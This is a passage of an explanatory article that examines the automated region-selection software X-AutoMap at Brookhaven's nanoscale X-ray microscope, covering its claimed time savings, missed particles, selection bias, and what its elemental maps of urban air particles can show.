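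Fukuto suggested that automated experiments may be better than autonomous ones for materials that researchers already know well, or where the range of possibilities is fairly narrow, and recommended autonomous experiments for new materials and large, complicated searches. By that standard, a fixed rule suits a researcher who wants to see many particles of iron with calcium, but is less suitable for finding out what kinds of particle a filter contains.

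### Whether X-AutoMap is AI

The system Deleon and colleagues describe uses classical computer vision and no machine learning. Its programmers specified every step of the detection. The team used archived data to adjust the settings, which somewhat resembles training, but people made each adjustment and could see its effect.

Whether this counts as artificial intelligence depends on how broadly the term is used. Computer vision has long been a branch of AI research, and in the 1980s companies sold programs made of hand-written rules as AI "expert systems". Today most people use the term to mean software that has learned from data, and in that sense X-AutoMap is not AI.

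Using the queue server does not make X-AutoMap an AI system, because the server runs the plans it receives whether they come from a person, a trained model or a list of rules. AI programs do use the same server. *Self-driving Multimodal Studies at User Facilities* (2023), by Phillip Maffettone and colleagues, describes people and AI agents sharing control of an NSLS-II beamline through one queue. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) describes how an agent's requests can reach an instrument through the server.

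The present system does not learn, but the X-AutoMap team intends to add machine learning. Deleon and colleagues propose models that would learn from patterns across large datasets, cope better with noise and adjust the thresholds during a run. They also propose Bayesian models, which update probabilities as data come in, to guide the sampling from tile to tile. If the first tiles showed that particles with copper and chromium were rare but present, such a model could prioritize the places where another such particle was most likely. The team expects this to improve the chances of finding rare kinds of particle.

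That work had not yet been done in the spring of 2026, several months after the preprint appeared. Brookhaven National Laboratory's job advertisement *Student Research Assistant* (29 April 2026) described X-AutoMap as "currently under development", with the integration of AI as a goal. The laboratory wanted a student to adapt deep vision models, such as vision transformers (neural networks that divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate), to recognise features in rare earth minerals. The student would also work on triggering a second kind of scan, which varies the beam's energy to determine an element's chemical state, such as whether iron has lost two electrons or three.

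Another project has brought machine learning to the same microscope. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *SYNAPS-I* (2026) reports that a team led by HXN's Hanfei Yan ran an experiment in which areas for detailed scans were also chosen without human intervention.

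## What the drop from 44 hours to 10 measures

The 44 and 10 hours in the title of Brookhaven's announcement refer to the same part of the city air sample, a square 200 micrometres on a side. A detailed scan of the whole square would have taken 44 hours. X-AutoMap took about 10 hours to survey the square and scan the areas it selected. The difference is the time saved by scanning only those areas in detail. It doesn't reliably show how much faster X-AutoMap is than a researcher who chooses areas by eye.

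### Rebuilding the two figures

Deleon and colleagues do not show how they arrived at 44 hours, but the figure can be calculated from their scan settings. With 50-nanometre steps, the square has 4,000 points along each side, or 16 million in all. At 10 milliseconds per point, measurement takes 160,000 seconds, or 44.4 hours. They report "over 44 hours", so they probably multiplied the number of points by the dwell time and left out any pauses.

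The survey used 500-nanometre steps and a dwell time of 5 milliseconds. For 160,000 points, that comes to 800 seconds of measuring, or about 13 minutes. This is one two-hundredth of the time for the exhaustive scan, because the survey has a hundredth of the points and half the dwell time.

The same settings set an upper limit on how much of the square the microscope scanned in detail. A 10-hour run has 35,200 seconds left after the survey, enough for 3.52 million points, or 22% of the square. The true share is lower if the 10 hours includes pauses. For example, a one-minute wait after surveying each of the 64 tiles would reduce it to just under 20%.

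The preprint doesn't include these intermediate sums, but its timing for a single tile allows a rough check. Deleon and colleagues report that the complete cycle for one tile, from survey to last detailed scan, typically takes under 10 minutes, depending on how many areas the program finds. A 10-hour run of 64 tiles averages 9.4 minutes per tile, which is consistent with that figure. Scanning a whole tile in detail would take 42 minutes.

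The system examined up to 500 particles in its 10 hours, according to *Científicos de Brookhaven desarrollan herramienta para optimizar el análisis de partículas contaminantes* (2026), an October article on the Spanish-language environmental news site EcoPortal. The preprint does not give this number. If it is right, the microscope spent about 70 seconds on each particle, enough to scan a square 4.2 micrometres on a side.

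That is a lot of room for particles that were mostly less than a micrometre across. Five hundred particles, each one micrometre wide, would cover only 1% of the sample square. Scanning a box 1.5 micrometres on a side around each of them would take 75 minutes in total. Much of the 10 hours therefore seems to have been spent on bare filter around the particles, on pauses, or on particles not included in the count. The boxes need some margin because the survey locates a particle only to within about half a micrometre, but tighter boxes might still save more time than any change to the rules about elements.

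### How the saving depends on the sample

Let $f$ be the fraction of the sample that the microscope scans in detail, and $T$ the time an exhaustive scan would take. At the settings the team used, the survey takes $0.005\,T$ and the detailed scans take $fT$. Ignoring pauses, the speed-up is

$$\frac{T}{0.005\,T + fT} = \frac{1}{f + 0.005}.$$

| Fraction scanned in detail | Measuring time for the 200-micrometre square | Speed-up |
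|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4 hours | 18 times |
| 22% | 10 hours | 4.4 times |
| 50% | 22 hours | 2 times |

The speed-up depends almost entirely on $f$, which depends on the sample and the rule. Drawing air through a filter for twice as long would collect roughly twice as many particles. If that doubled the area inside the boxes, the speed-up would fall from 4.4 to 2.2. A stricter rule would raise it. A rule that selected nothing would give the largest possible speed-up, 200 times, but no detailed images, so the speed-up means little without some account of what the scans found.

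The hours saved also depend on the step size, although the speed-up hardly does. With 10-nanometre steps, an exhaustive scan of the same square would take 1,111 hours, and scanning 22% of it would take about 245. That would save 866 hours instead of 34, for a speed-up of 4.5 times.

Pauses add proportionally more time to small scans than to large ones. A fly scan has to slow down and turn round at the end of every line. At 5 micrometres a second, a line across a whole tile takes 5 seconds, while a line across a box 2.5 micrometres wide takes half a second. If each turn also took half a second, a detailed scan of a full tile would take 10% longer, but the scan of a box 2.5 by 2 micrometres would take 40 seconds instead of 20. If every box were that size, the microscope could have covered only about 11% of the square in its 10 hours.

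Deleon and colleagues do not say whether their 10 hours includes such pauses. They call it "total scan time" in one place and "high-resolution acquisition time" in another. If it includes them, the comparison slightly understates X-AutoMap's speed-up, because the 44 hours apparently leaves them out. With half-second turns, the exhaustive scan would take 49 hours and the speed-up would be 4.9. If the 10 hours leaves out the pauses, the microscope was in use for longer than that.

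### Testing the headline

The announcement is titled *From 44 Hours to 10: Automation Accelerates Nanoscale X-ray Analysis*. A reader could reasonably infer four things from the title, each of which needs some qualification: that researchers used to need 44 hours for a job that now takes 10, that automation made the difference, that the whole analysis became faster, and that the gain applies to nanoscale X-ray work in general.

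Researchers rarely have reason to spend 44 hours on such a square, since they usually pick areas by hand from a quick survey. Doing so would use more than half of the 80 hours an average successful proposal receives across NSLS-II. A researcher with only 10 hours could also scan the whole square in 105-nanometre steps, though a particle 1 micrometre wide would then span about 10 scan points instead of 20.

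Researchers in this field nevertheless often compare their methods with an exhaustive scan. Argonne National Laboratory's *AI drives autonomous scanning microscopy* describes FAST, a program that uses the data collected so far to choose the next points to measure, and contrasts it with traditional approaches that scan every point. An Argonne research group makes a similar comparison in *Autonomous X-ray Characterization*, which describes traditional experiments as often requiring exhaustive data collection. Fukuto's 11 days for the nanorod film was also an estimate for a complete grid.

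The exhaustive scan is a useful baseline because anyone can calculate its duration from the scan settings, whereas the time an expert needs varies with the expert, the sample and the time of day. It is also a fair comparison for researchers who don't know where the interesting parts of a sample are, which Argonne considers the usual situation. But researchers at HXN can find most bright particles with a 13-minute survey, so for them the exhaustive scan is an unusually slow alternative.

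In the announcement, Brookhaven National Laboratory also gives a different baseline, saying that finding and scanning particles by hand takes several days. This is a general description of how long such studies last, and the preprint does not time them. The 44-hour figure does not measure that manual work, although the two are easy to confuse because 44 hours is nearly two days.

Press coverage has presented the 44 hours, which were calculated for a scan with no selection, as the time manual work takes. In October, EcoPortal described them as the manual data collection that a sample of 500 particles would normally require at HXN. In November, its *Brookhaven desarrolla una tecnología de rayos X que acelera la identificación* (2026) treated them as time people had spent, comparing 10 hours for 500 particles with the 44 hours that "otros métodos manuales" (other manual methods) had taken. Both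 figures were in the preprint of November 2025, and the laboratory repeated them eleven months later when it announced the published article.

An exhaustive scan would also give a detailed map of the whole square, which researchers could search years later for any combination of elements, such as copper with chromium. The 10-hour run leaves at least 78% of the square with only the survey's 500-nanometre map, so a new question may require a new scan. X-AutoMap also missed about 20% of the potential features. If an exhaustive scan would have caught them all, X-AutoMap imaged about 3.6 times as many features per hour, rather than 4.4 times.

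Deleon and colleagues claim a reduction only in acquisition time, the time spent collecting data. They do not report how long they spent adjusting the settings beforehand, fitting the spectra afterwards or working out what the particles were. Computer processing should become faster too, because there are 3.5 million detailed spectra to fit instead of 16 million. But a researcher who wants to examine each of several hundred particles still has about as much work to do.

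The saving was measured on one square of one kind of sample, with rules based on iron, calcium and silicon. Deleon and colleagues report that HXN uses X-AutoMap for a variety of materials, but they give times only for the city air sample. A mineral section with iron throughout could easily need detailed scans across half its area, while a nearly clean filter might need them across only 1%.

### Skipping points and doing without a person

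The drop from 44 hours to 10 reflects only the smaller number of points the microscope measures. X-AutoMap can also save time by removing the need for a person to decide where to scan, but the comparison doesn't include that saving. The exhaustive scan would require less human judgement than the targeted one, because a user could queue all 64 tiles and leave them to run without choosing any areas or writing a rule.

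People have long decided which points to skip without automation. In the Brazilian study of tungsten disulphide flakes, the researchers chose the area for the detailed map themselves. Their speed-up was about 17 times, counting one such map and using the same calculation as for Brookhaven's figure. It was larger than X-AutoMap's mainly because the map covered only 6% of the square.

If a researcher at HXN drew the same boxes on the same survey as X-AutoMap, the detailed scans would take the same time. The beam time would differ only by how long the microscope was idle while the researcher chose areas and entered their coordinates. If that took five minutes per tile, the 64 tiles would take 5 hours and 20 minutes, compared with about an hour at most for the software. The run would then last a little over 14 hours instead of 10, making X-AutoMap 1.4 times as fast.

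Even this assumes a rather inefficient researcher. Someone could choose areas in one tile while the microscope scanned another, or survey the whole square first and choose all the areas at once. Either way, the microscope would hardly sit idle. An expert might also finish sooner than the program by drawing tighter boxes or stopping after twenty grains of rust. But a tired or inexperienced user could take much longer than five minutes per tile, and a crowded tile with dozens of particles would slow anyone down.

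Deleon and colleagues report no timed trial against an expert choosing areas by hand, so the size of this gain is unknown. Such a trial would be fairly easy to arrange. The expert and the program could work from the same survey, and the team could record the hours of beam time and expert attention each used and the number of wanted particles each imaged. An exhaustive scan of a few tiles, at 42 minutes each, would show which particles those tiles contained.

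There is some reason to expect a substantial gain in other experiments. MoveTheNeedle.news' *How do you map a microchip in real time?* (2026), a news article about an AI agent at Argonne, reports that teams studying semiconductors often spend a significant part of their allotted time locating a microscopic feature. It gives no figures, and finding one boundary on a chip is a different problem from finding hundreds of particles on a filter. Still, the instrument produces little of value during these searches, and a program that needs at most a minute to decide where to scan could recover some of that time.

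The human delay will also matter more as scanning gets faster. The U.S. Department of Energy's *One Day's Work in an Hour* (2026) describes a newer microscope that makes 3D images 20 times faster than its predecessor. Five minutes of choosing is a modest addition to a tile that takes nine minutes to scan, but it would take up most of the session if scanning took thirty seconds.

### The value of unattended nights

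X-AutoMap could be worth using even if it needed as much beam time as an expert. During a 10-hour overnight run, a person working tile by tile would have to choose new areas about every nine minutes. A researcher working alone at the microscope for 12 hours a day would leave it idle for the other 12. A program that kept it running could double the data from the same allotment of beam time without scanning any faster.

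Larger teams usually avoid the idle hours by taking shifts, so automation mostly gives them more rest, and perhaps leads to fewer bad choices at night. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *AI/ML's Bright Future at NSLS-II* lists lighter workloads for users and staff, along with productivity, among the benefits of automation at the facility. A comparison of scan times doesn't measure the change in workload.

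The microscope could also run overnight without X-AutoMap, because the Bluesky queue accepts areas that a person has chosen. A researcher could make the 13-minute survey in the late afternoon, draw boxes around the areas of interest and leave the microscope to scan them for ten hours.

Drawing 500 boxes by hand, at 30 seconds each, would take more than four hours. That may be tolerable for one square, but a team could scan six in a 60-hour weekend, and drawing the boxes for all six would take about 25 hours. X-AutoMap makes the list of boxes itself, so the amount a team can scan no longer depends on how many boxes someone is willing to draw.

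## What the automated search misses, and whether it removes bias

X-AutoMap missed about 20% of the features it could have scanned in the city air sample. Deleon and colleagues attribute most of these misses to weak signals or the limits of the rules, and consider them acceptable given the time saved. One of their images shows some of the misses in yellow boxes and the selected areas in white boxes.

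The preprint does not explain how the team counted the features, how many there were, or how many misses came from each of the two causes. It calls them "potential" features in one place and "expected" features in another. If the microscope examined 500 particles, as EcoPortal reported, and these were the 80% that the program found, the program would have missed 125 of 625.

The count probably came from the survey maps, because the team does not report a detailed scan of the areas that the program skipped. If so, the 20% leaves out particles that were too faint to see in the survey or that the beam never touched. The survey's lines are 500 nanometres apart. If the beam was about 15 nanometres wide, as in the measurements by Masteghin and colleagues, it would miss a particle 100 nanometres across about 77% of the time.

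On the other hand, some of the 20% may not be mistakes. A "not silicon" rule is meant to skip soil grains. If the team counted those grains as missed features, the 20% includes particles that the program skipped as the user asked. The share of wanted particles that X-AutoMap missed could therefore be higher or lower than 20%.

### Recall and precision

Two measures are commonly used to judge a search. Recall is the share of the wanted particles that the program finds, and precision is the share of its chosen areas that were worth choosing. If $F$ is the number of wanted particles found, $M$ the number missed and $W$ the number of wasted scans, and each useful scan contains one wanted particle, then

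$$\text{recall} = \frac{F}{F+M}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{F}{F+W}.$$

Suppose a sample contains 100 wanted particles and the program scans 160 areas, 80 of which contain one each. Its recall is 80%, because it finds 80 of the 100 particles, and its precision is 50%, because half the areas it scans contain one.

If all the features X-AutoMap missed were wanted, its recall was about 80%. Its precision is unknown because the preprint does not give the number of wasted scans. Some detailed scans showed iron-rich grains beside separate grains of other elements. A researcher looking for mixed particles would count those scans as wasted, but one studying how particles clump together might not.

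Lowering the brightness cut-off would raise recall but lower precision. If X-AutoMap could have picked out the missing 20% without any extra false alarms, scanning them would have added only about a quarter to the scan time, or roughly 2.5 hours. The actual increase would be larger because a lower cut-off would also put boxes around empty filter. Without knowing how many of these boxes to expect, a reader cannot judge whether the team's cut-off balances recall and precision well.

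Brookhaven National Laboratory says in its announcement that the software speeds up the work "while improving precision". If it means precision as defined above, the team would have to show the improvement by comparing the share of wasted scans with the share when people choose areas by hand, and the preprint gives neither. The laboratory may instead mean finer detail. The detailed scans do have steps ten times smaller than the survey's, but a researcher choosing areas by hand could use the same steps.

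Precision usually means that repeated measurements agree. A fixed rule could plausibly improve it, since a rule is easier to repeat than a choice by eye. Deleon and colleagues describe the targeting as reproducible, but they do not report comparing two surveys of the same tile. Two surveys would differ somewhat because X-rays arrive at random. If a particle yields 10 photons on average and needs at least 10 to pass the cut-off, it will pass in about 54% of surveys, and two surveys will give different results for it about half the time.

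### Why it matters which particles are missing

The effect of missing 20% of the particles depends on which ones are lost. Suppose a square contains 100 wanted particles, 95 of a common kind and five of a rare, faint kind.

| | Common particles found | Rare particles found | Estimated share of the rare kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing missed | 95 | 5 | 5% |
| 20 missed at random (average) | 76 | 4 | 5% |
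| Faintest 20 missed | 80 | 0 | 0% |

If the program misses 20 particles at random, it misses one of the five rare ones on average, and their estimated share stays at about 5%. It finds all five about a third of the time and misses all five about once in 5,000 times. A researcher who knows the recall is 80% can divide the counts by 0.8 to estimate the true numbers.

If the program misses the faintest 20 particles, and these include the five rare ones, the researcher will conclude that the rare kind is absent. Dividing the count by 0.8 to correct for the missed particles does not help, because the count is zero. Scanning ten more squares of the filter would improve the estimate if the losses were random, but here it would add ten more zeros and make the wrong conclusion look better supported.

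Weak signals were one of the main causes of misses in the real sample, so the misses were not random. Small particles are especially likely to be faint, because a particle half as wide contains an eighth as much material. The selected particles may therefore be larger, on average, than the ones on the filter. The rules also exclude particles with certain chemical combinations, however bright they are.

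These limitations matter a great deal to a researcher who wants to know how common particles containing iron and calcium are, or how large they usually are, but not much to one who only needs good images of some of them.

### Automated electron microscopes

Researchers who study air particles with electron microscopes have dealt with similar problems for decades. Engineers developed computer-controlled scanning electron microscopy in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Conner, Norris and colleagues (2001), in *Individual Particle Analysis of Indoor, Outdoor and Community Samples*, used it for a US Environmental Protection Agency study of the air in and around a retirement home near Baltimore. The microscope sweeps an electron beam across a piece of filter. Heavier elements scatter more electrons back and look brighter, and the program treats any patch above a brightness threshold as a possible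 particle. It then records the particle's size, shape and X-ray spectrum.

Electron microscopy is much faster than X-AutoMap. Liu, Tong and colleagues (2026) put its speed at thousands of particles an hour, whereas X-AutoMap's 500 particles in 10 hours is 50 an hour. In *Microscopic characteristics and source identification of ambient particles based on electron microscopy*, they measured 61,086 particles, each 0.2 to 10 micrometres wide, in 18 samples from Benxi, a steel-making city in China, or about 3,400 per sample. They sorted the particles into ten types, such as soil dust, coal ash and metal particles, and estimated how much each type contributed to the pollution.

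The microscope in Benxi analysed so many particles partly because it took just a single one-second spectrum at the centre of each. A single spectrum can show that a particle contains iron and calcium, but not whether they are mixed or in separate grains. X-AutoMap's detailed scans take about 300 measurements across a round particle 1 micrometre wide, enough to tell the difference. The two methods could work well together if an electron microscope counted the particles of each kind and HXN imaged some of each.

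Some electron microscope studies also use a quick scan to decide which particles to measure more carefully. *Size-fractionated carbonaceous and iron-rich particulate matter in urban environments*, a study of air in France and Senegal, used a 0.1-second first scan to discard particles with less than 5% iron or zinc by weight. As with X-AutoMap, the discarded particles were not scanned again.

Electron microscopy also misses particles. Conner and colleagues warn that their counts of carbon-rich, sulphate and other light-element particles are lower limits, because such particles barely stand out from the filter. According to Liu and colleagues, microscope studies usually underestimate organic particles because these tend to decompose under the electron beam. *Evaluation of Computer-Controlled Scanning Electron Microscopy*, which tested the method on city air, also found errors from missed and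 overlapping particles. According to the paper, a person could correct most of these errors by reviewing the data afterwards, or avoid them by not overloading the filter.

Reviewing only the particles that a program selects can improve precision but not recall. *Abundance of microplastics and nanoplastics in urban atmosphere* used an automated microscope to analyse more than 6,000 particles per sample and select those containing carbon. The researchers then reviewed these manually and removed those shaped like soot or fly ash, the fine ash carried off in smoke. This kept soot out of the plastics count but could not recover plastic particles the program had missed.

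### Whether a written rule reduces bias

Brookhaven National Laboratory warns that choosing particles by hand can introduce selection bias, a systematic difference between the chosen particles and those on the filter. A specialist in brake wear, for example, may be drawn to iron. Applying one rule to every tile should reduce this bias, mainly because the selection depends less on the person.

However, a consistent search can still be biased. A fixed rule removes the variation between people and between times of day, but if it favours bright particles, it does so in every tile. Ten researchers with different habits might find more kinds of particle between them than one rule would in ten runs.

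Adaptive thresholding can also treat identical particles differently, because a faint particle that passes the threshold on bare filter may fail it next to a bright one.

Electron microscopy provides some evidence that people and programs give different results. *Comparison of operator- and computer-controlled scanning electron microscopy of particles* (Hammer, Ebert and Weinbruch, 2019) reports large systematic differences between the two methods on the same samples, which came from five sites in Germany, Switzerland and Cyprus. An operator examined about 500 particles per sample, and the computer-controlled microscope examined between 1,103 and 6,940. The differences do not show which method is more accurate, and neither does the computer's larger count, because a program can repeat the same error thousands of times.

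Another objection is that an expert writes the rule. Someone who asks for iron and calcium without silicon has already decided what is interesting, and also uses judgement to set the brightness and size limits.

A written rule can bias the sample, but other people can inspect it, run it again and change it. In the Baltimore study, salt covered many of the filters on days when the wind came off the sea, and measuring it all would have left too little time for other particles. Conner and colleagues therefore wrote a rule that rejected most of the salt. They biased the sample deliberately and openly, so readers can take the bias into account.

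The researchers' rule for identifying fly ash misclassified some particles. Ash from burning fuel often forms spheres, and when the researchers looked through the stored images, they found spherical particles that the rule had classed as ordinary minerals, along with particles it had wrongly classed as ash. They reassigned both groups and corrected the counts. This would have been much harder if an operator had sorted the particles by eye and recorded only the totals.

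X-AutoMap has some of the same advantages. It saves the settings of each scan, and another researcher could rerun the rule on the stored survey with a lower brightness cut-off. But Conner and colleagues had images of the particles they misclassified, whereas X-AutoMap has only a few survey pixels for each particle it skips.

Users can also make the search less consistent by changing its settings during a run. If someone lowers the cut-off halfway through, the second half of the sample may appear to have more small particles than the first. A researcher comparing the two halves would have to check the saved settings or apply one cut-off to the whole survey afterwards.

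X-AutoMap makes the selection more consistent and its biases easier to examine. The team has not reported a comparison between those biases and an expert's, so it is unknown whether they are smaller.

### How much one small square can represent

The square of city air sample has an area of 0.04 square millimetres. The preprint does not give the filter's size, but the Baltimore study used filters 47 millimetres across, a common size. The square would cover about 1/43,000 of a filter that size.

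This fraction matters less than it might seem. If particles land on the filter independently and evenly, the accuracy of an estimate depends mainly on how many of them the researcher measures. For a kind that makes up a share $p$ of all particles, the standard error in a random sample of $n$ particles is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With 500 particles and a true share of 5%, the error is about one percentage point. Conner and colleagues considered 500 to 1,000 particles enough to represent a sample, depending on its complexity, and measured up to 2,000 per analysis because they would later exclude some.

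Rare kinds need larger samples. The chance of finding at least one particle of a given kind is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If one particle in a thousand is of that kind, a random sample of 500 will contain none about 61% of the time. A researcher would need to measure about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. *Evaluation of Computer-Controlled Scanning Electron Microscopy* reports that several hundred particles are enough for many purposes, but that estimates for minor kinds fluctuate because so few particles belong to them.

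X-AutoMap's 500 particles are not a random sample, so these formulas do not apply to them. Even 50,000 particles chosen for their iron and calcium would not show what share of the filter's particles contain those elements. The survey maps are better for estimating that share because they cover the whole square, though they miss the faintest particles and cannot separate particles that are close together.

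The square may also be unusual if particles landed unevenly, for example because more air flowed through one part of the filter. The team placed its 64 tiles side by side. Spreading them across the sample would add only the time needed to move between them, and would show whether one part differed from another. The French and Senegalese study covered 1 square millimetre per filter, 25 times the area of X-AutoMap's square, but its 252 fields of view overlapped, so they may also have come from a single patch.

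Researchers can at least report how much of a sample they searched. *Particle Morphology and Elemental Analysis of Lung Tissue from Post-9/11 Military Personnel* used an automated electron microscope on particles from lung tissue. The program stopped after 56 fields of view or 1,500 features, whichever came first, and the paper reports that 56 fields covered only 0.06% of the filter's area.

Even a complete scan of one filter would represent the air at only one place and time. Liu and colleagues sampled the air at two sites in Benxi in three seasons and found clear differences. The site near steel mills and homes had more fine particles from industry and combustion, while the one near mines had more dust. Deleon and colleagues used their sample to show that the software could find and image several kinds of particle, and an area of 0.04 square millimetres was enough for that. They do not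 claim to have measured the make-up of a city's air.

### Estimating the misses

The X-AutoMap team could measure recall by adding artificial particles, with realistic noise, to real survey maps and counting how many the program finds at each size and brightness. *Advancing Source Apportionment of Atmospheric Particles* also used data with known answers, testing a program that traces particles to their sources on a virtual data set, and found an average error of 0.60% in particle number. Adding artificial particles would take no beam time, but the accuracy of the result would depend on the team's assumptions about what real particles look like.

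Randomly placed detailed scans would test the program on the real sample. After X-AutoMap had chosen its areas, it would add small boxes at random positions in the rest of the square. Any wanted particle in these boxes would be one that the program had missed. If the random boxes cover a fraction $q$ of the unselected area and contain $m$ wanted particles, the estimated number missed in the whole square is

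$$\hat{M}=\frac{m}{q}.$$

Suppose X-AutoMap has found 500 wanted particles and left 78% of the square, or 31,200 square micrometres, unselected. At the usual settings, one extra hour of measuring covers 900 square micrometres, about 2.9% of the unselected area. If the random boxes measured in that hour contain four wanted particles, X-AutoMap has missed an estimated 139, which gives a recall of about 78% (500 of 639). The researcher would count a particle only if its centre lay inside a box, to avoid overcounting.

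Four particles are too few for an accurate estimate. The count could typically vary by two either way by chance, which would put the recall anywhere from 71% to 88%. Five hours of random scans would give a much better estimate but make the run 50% longer. One hour could still reveal a serious problem, because if the program had missed 1,000 particles instead of 139, the random boxes would contain about 29 of them on average.

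The team could learn more from the same hour of random scans by concentrating them where the survey showed a signal just below the cut-off. Boxes there might have a one-in-ten chance of being scanned, and boxes on apparently bare filter a one-in-a-hundred chance. Each missed particle the scans found would then count as ten or a hundred in the estimate, depending on where it was found. The bare areas still need some scans, because only those would find particles that fell between the survey's lines.

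## What the particle images show and what they can say about health

The detailed scans show where iron, calcium and silicon lie within individual particles. Deleon and colleagues sort the particles into three types. In type 1, the elements lie side by side without mixing, for example an iron-rich spot next to areas rich in calcium and silicon. In type 2, all three elements occur together. In type 3, two of the elements partly overlap and the third is separate.

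The team interprets the side-by-side particles as chemically separate particles stuck together, and the fully mixed ones as chemical or physical mixtures. It suggests that the partly overlapping ones come from "complex formation", which it does not define, or from some mixing at the surface. The preprint shows examples of each type but gives no counts. Counts would not show how common each type is on the filter, because a rule selected the particles.

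### How far the images can show mixing

An elemental map is a flat picture of a three-dimensional particle. X-rays of 12 keV pass through most particles of this size, so the detector counts fluorescence from the particle's whole depth. An iron grain sitting on top of a calcium grain can therefore look like a mixture of the two. Scanning the particle again from another angle would separate the two grains.

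The 50-nanometre steps are also too coarse to show finer structure. Pattammattel, Leppert and colleagues used an electron microscope and found iron-rich clusters of grains only 10 to 20 nanometres wide inside carbon particles (*Iron speciation in particulate matter (PM2.5) from urban Los Angeles*, 2020). A particle packed with such grains would probably look evenly mixed in one of X-AutoMap's detailed scans.

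The images don't show when side-by-side particles came together. They may have collided in the air, landed next to each other on the filter, or come together when the team mounted the sample. If 625 particles lay at random on the 200-micrometre square, about 5% would have another particle's centre within 1 micrometre of their own. The number 625 comes from EcoPortal's count and the 20% miss rate. Chance neighbours are probably more common than that, because a real filter also holds particles that the survey missed.

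Grains that stick together in the air reach the same spot in the lung, while grains that merely landed next to each other on a filter would have arrived separately. Particles made of unlike parts do exist. *Nanoscale observation of PM2.5 incorporated into mammalian cells* describes one with a carbon part and a part rich in aluminium, oxygen and calcium. But the researchers had suspended their particles in salt solution and shaken them with ultrasound, so the parts of that particle may not have joined in the air either.

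### Silicon in the selected particles

All three types contain silicon, although the example rule for this sample excludes it. The team may have used other rules as well, since Deleon and colleagues write only that areas without silicon "were prioritized". That could mean the microscope scanned those areas first and others later.

The survey may also have missed the silicon against the background from the windows under the sample. The detailed scan spends one second on the area of one survey pixel, 200 times the survey's 5 milliseconds, so silicon that was lost in the background could become obvious. Deleon and colleagues report that low contrast and background made many features hard to interpret until the detailed scans. The team could settle this by publishing the rule behind each image.

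### Iron in Los Angeles air

Pattammattel and O'Day, two of X-AutoMap's authors, had already studied urban particles for the Los Angeles paper. They and their colleagues collected PM2.5 in November and early December 2016 at two sites, one beside the international airport and the other just downwind of a freeway near the city centre. Iron made up about 4% of the particles' mass at both sites.

The team wanted to know what form the iron took. It used X-ray absorption spectroscopy, which varies the energy of the beam around the threshold for freeing an iron atom's innermost electrons, at 7.112 keV. The exact threshold and the shape of the spectrum depend on how many electrons the iron has lost and which atoms surround it. The researchers modelled the spectrum of a whole sample as a weighted sum of spectra from known compounds,

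$$\mu(E) \approx \sum_i f_i\,\mu_i(E),$$

where $\mu(E)$ is the sample's absorption at energy $E$, $\mu_i(E)$ that of compound $i$, and $f_i$ the weight that gives the compound's approximate share of the iron.

| Form of iron | Share of the iron | Most likely origin, according to the team |
|---|---|---|
| Ferrihydrite, a poorly crystalline iron hydroxide | 34–52% | weathering of the other forms |
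| Hematite, an iron oxide | 13–23% | mostly combustion, some brake wear |
| Magnetite, a less oxidised iron oxide | 10–24% | mostly brake wear |
| Mica-like and clay-like silicates | 16–23% | mostly brake pad filler, perhaps some soil |
| Metallic iron | 2–6% where detected | brake or engine wear |

The ranges partly reflect uncertainty in the method. For one airport sample, fitting two different parts of the same spectrum gave 52% and 38% for ferrihydrite. The whole-sample spectra showed metallic iron only at the freeway site, though measurements of smaller spots also detected some at the airport. Pattammattel and colleagues describe their samples as a single snapshot and expect the proportions to vary with place and time.

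The researchers concluded that most of the iron came from traffic because copper often accompanied it, as it does in brake dust, and some particles contained barium and sulphur or zirconium, which also suggest brake pads as a source. The source of the silicates is less certain. Brake pads often contain vermiculite, a mineral that becomes mica-like when heated, and the heated form is hard to distinguish from similar soil minerals by its spectrum.

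If the attribution is right, it weakens the reasoning behind X-AutoMap's example rule. Deleon and colleagues treat iron and calcium without silicon as a likely sign of human origin. About a fifth of the iron in Los Angeles was in silicates that probably came mostly from brakes, and several of the likely brake fragments also contained silicon. The rule would exclude such particles if the survey detected their silicon. The rule may find some man-made particles, but it would be a poor way to search for brake wear.

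The dust on a Stockholm subway platform illustrates the same problem. According to *Novel Approach to Assess the Toxicity of PM2.5 on a Subway Platform*, the dust was 47% iron, 1.1% silicon and 0.5% calcium by weight. These averages do not show which particles held the silicon, but the dust contained more silicon, which the rule forbids, than calcium, which it requires.

A particle's shape can help identify its source. In Monterrey, Mexico, *Sequential SEM-EDS, PLM, and MRS Microanalysis of Individual Atmospheric Particles* attributed spherical iron-rich particles to metalworking, irregular ones to wear of car parts and prism-shaped ones to natural sources. However, Pattammattel and colleagues thought the iron-bearing spheres in Los Angeles probably came from vehicles. Similar spheres in Shanghai had been attributed to coal ash, but California has no coal-fired power plants. Because the same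 shape may indicate different sources in different cities, interpreting X-AutoMap's images would require local knowledge.

### What elemental maps leave out

XRF identifies elements but not the compounds they form. Pattammattel, Tappero and colleagues (2022), in *Multimodal X-ray nano-spectromicroscopy analysis of chemically heterogeneous systems*, demonstrated this at HXN with a particle they made by mixing four iron-containing materials: pyrite, lithium iron phosphate, stainless steel and hematite. The maps showed sulphur from the pyrite, phosphorus from the phosphate and chromium from the steel. The researchers could not confirm the hematite, which consists only of iron and oxygen, because oxygen's fluorescence is too weak to reach the detector.

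Even when the levels of two elements rise and fall together, their chemical form can be uncertain. The researchers point out that iron with sulphur could be a sulphide, a sulphate or something else. The same applies to X-AutoMap's images, where calcium could be in limestone, gypsum or cement.

To identify the compounds, the team mapped the particle at 73 beam energies around the iron threshold, with 160 by 160 points in each map. This took about 24 hours, averaging 46 milliseconds per measurement. At that rate, mapping a 1.5-micrometre square in 50-nanometre steps would take about 51 minutes. Doing this for 500 particles would take more than 420 hours, over five times the average allotment for an NSLS-II proposal. Elemental maps could help researchers choose the few particles worth the extra time. The laboratory plans to have X-AutoMap trigger such scans, which would make this selection easier.

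The compounds in particle pollution can change even when its total mass and the elements present hardly do. In *Iron Speciation in Respirable Particulate Matter and Implications for Human Health*, O'Day, Pattammattel and colleagues (2022) compared samples from two consecutive winter weeks in Fresno, California. Total PM2.5 stayed about the same, but the share of iron bound to organic carbon rose from an undetectable level to about 70%, while metallic iron fell from about 32% to 4%. An elemental map would show iron in both weeks but give little indication that its form had changed.

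### Why the arrangement might matter

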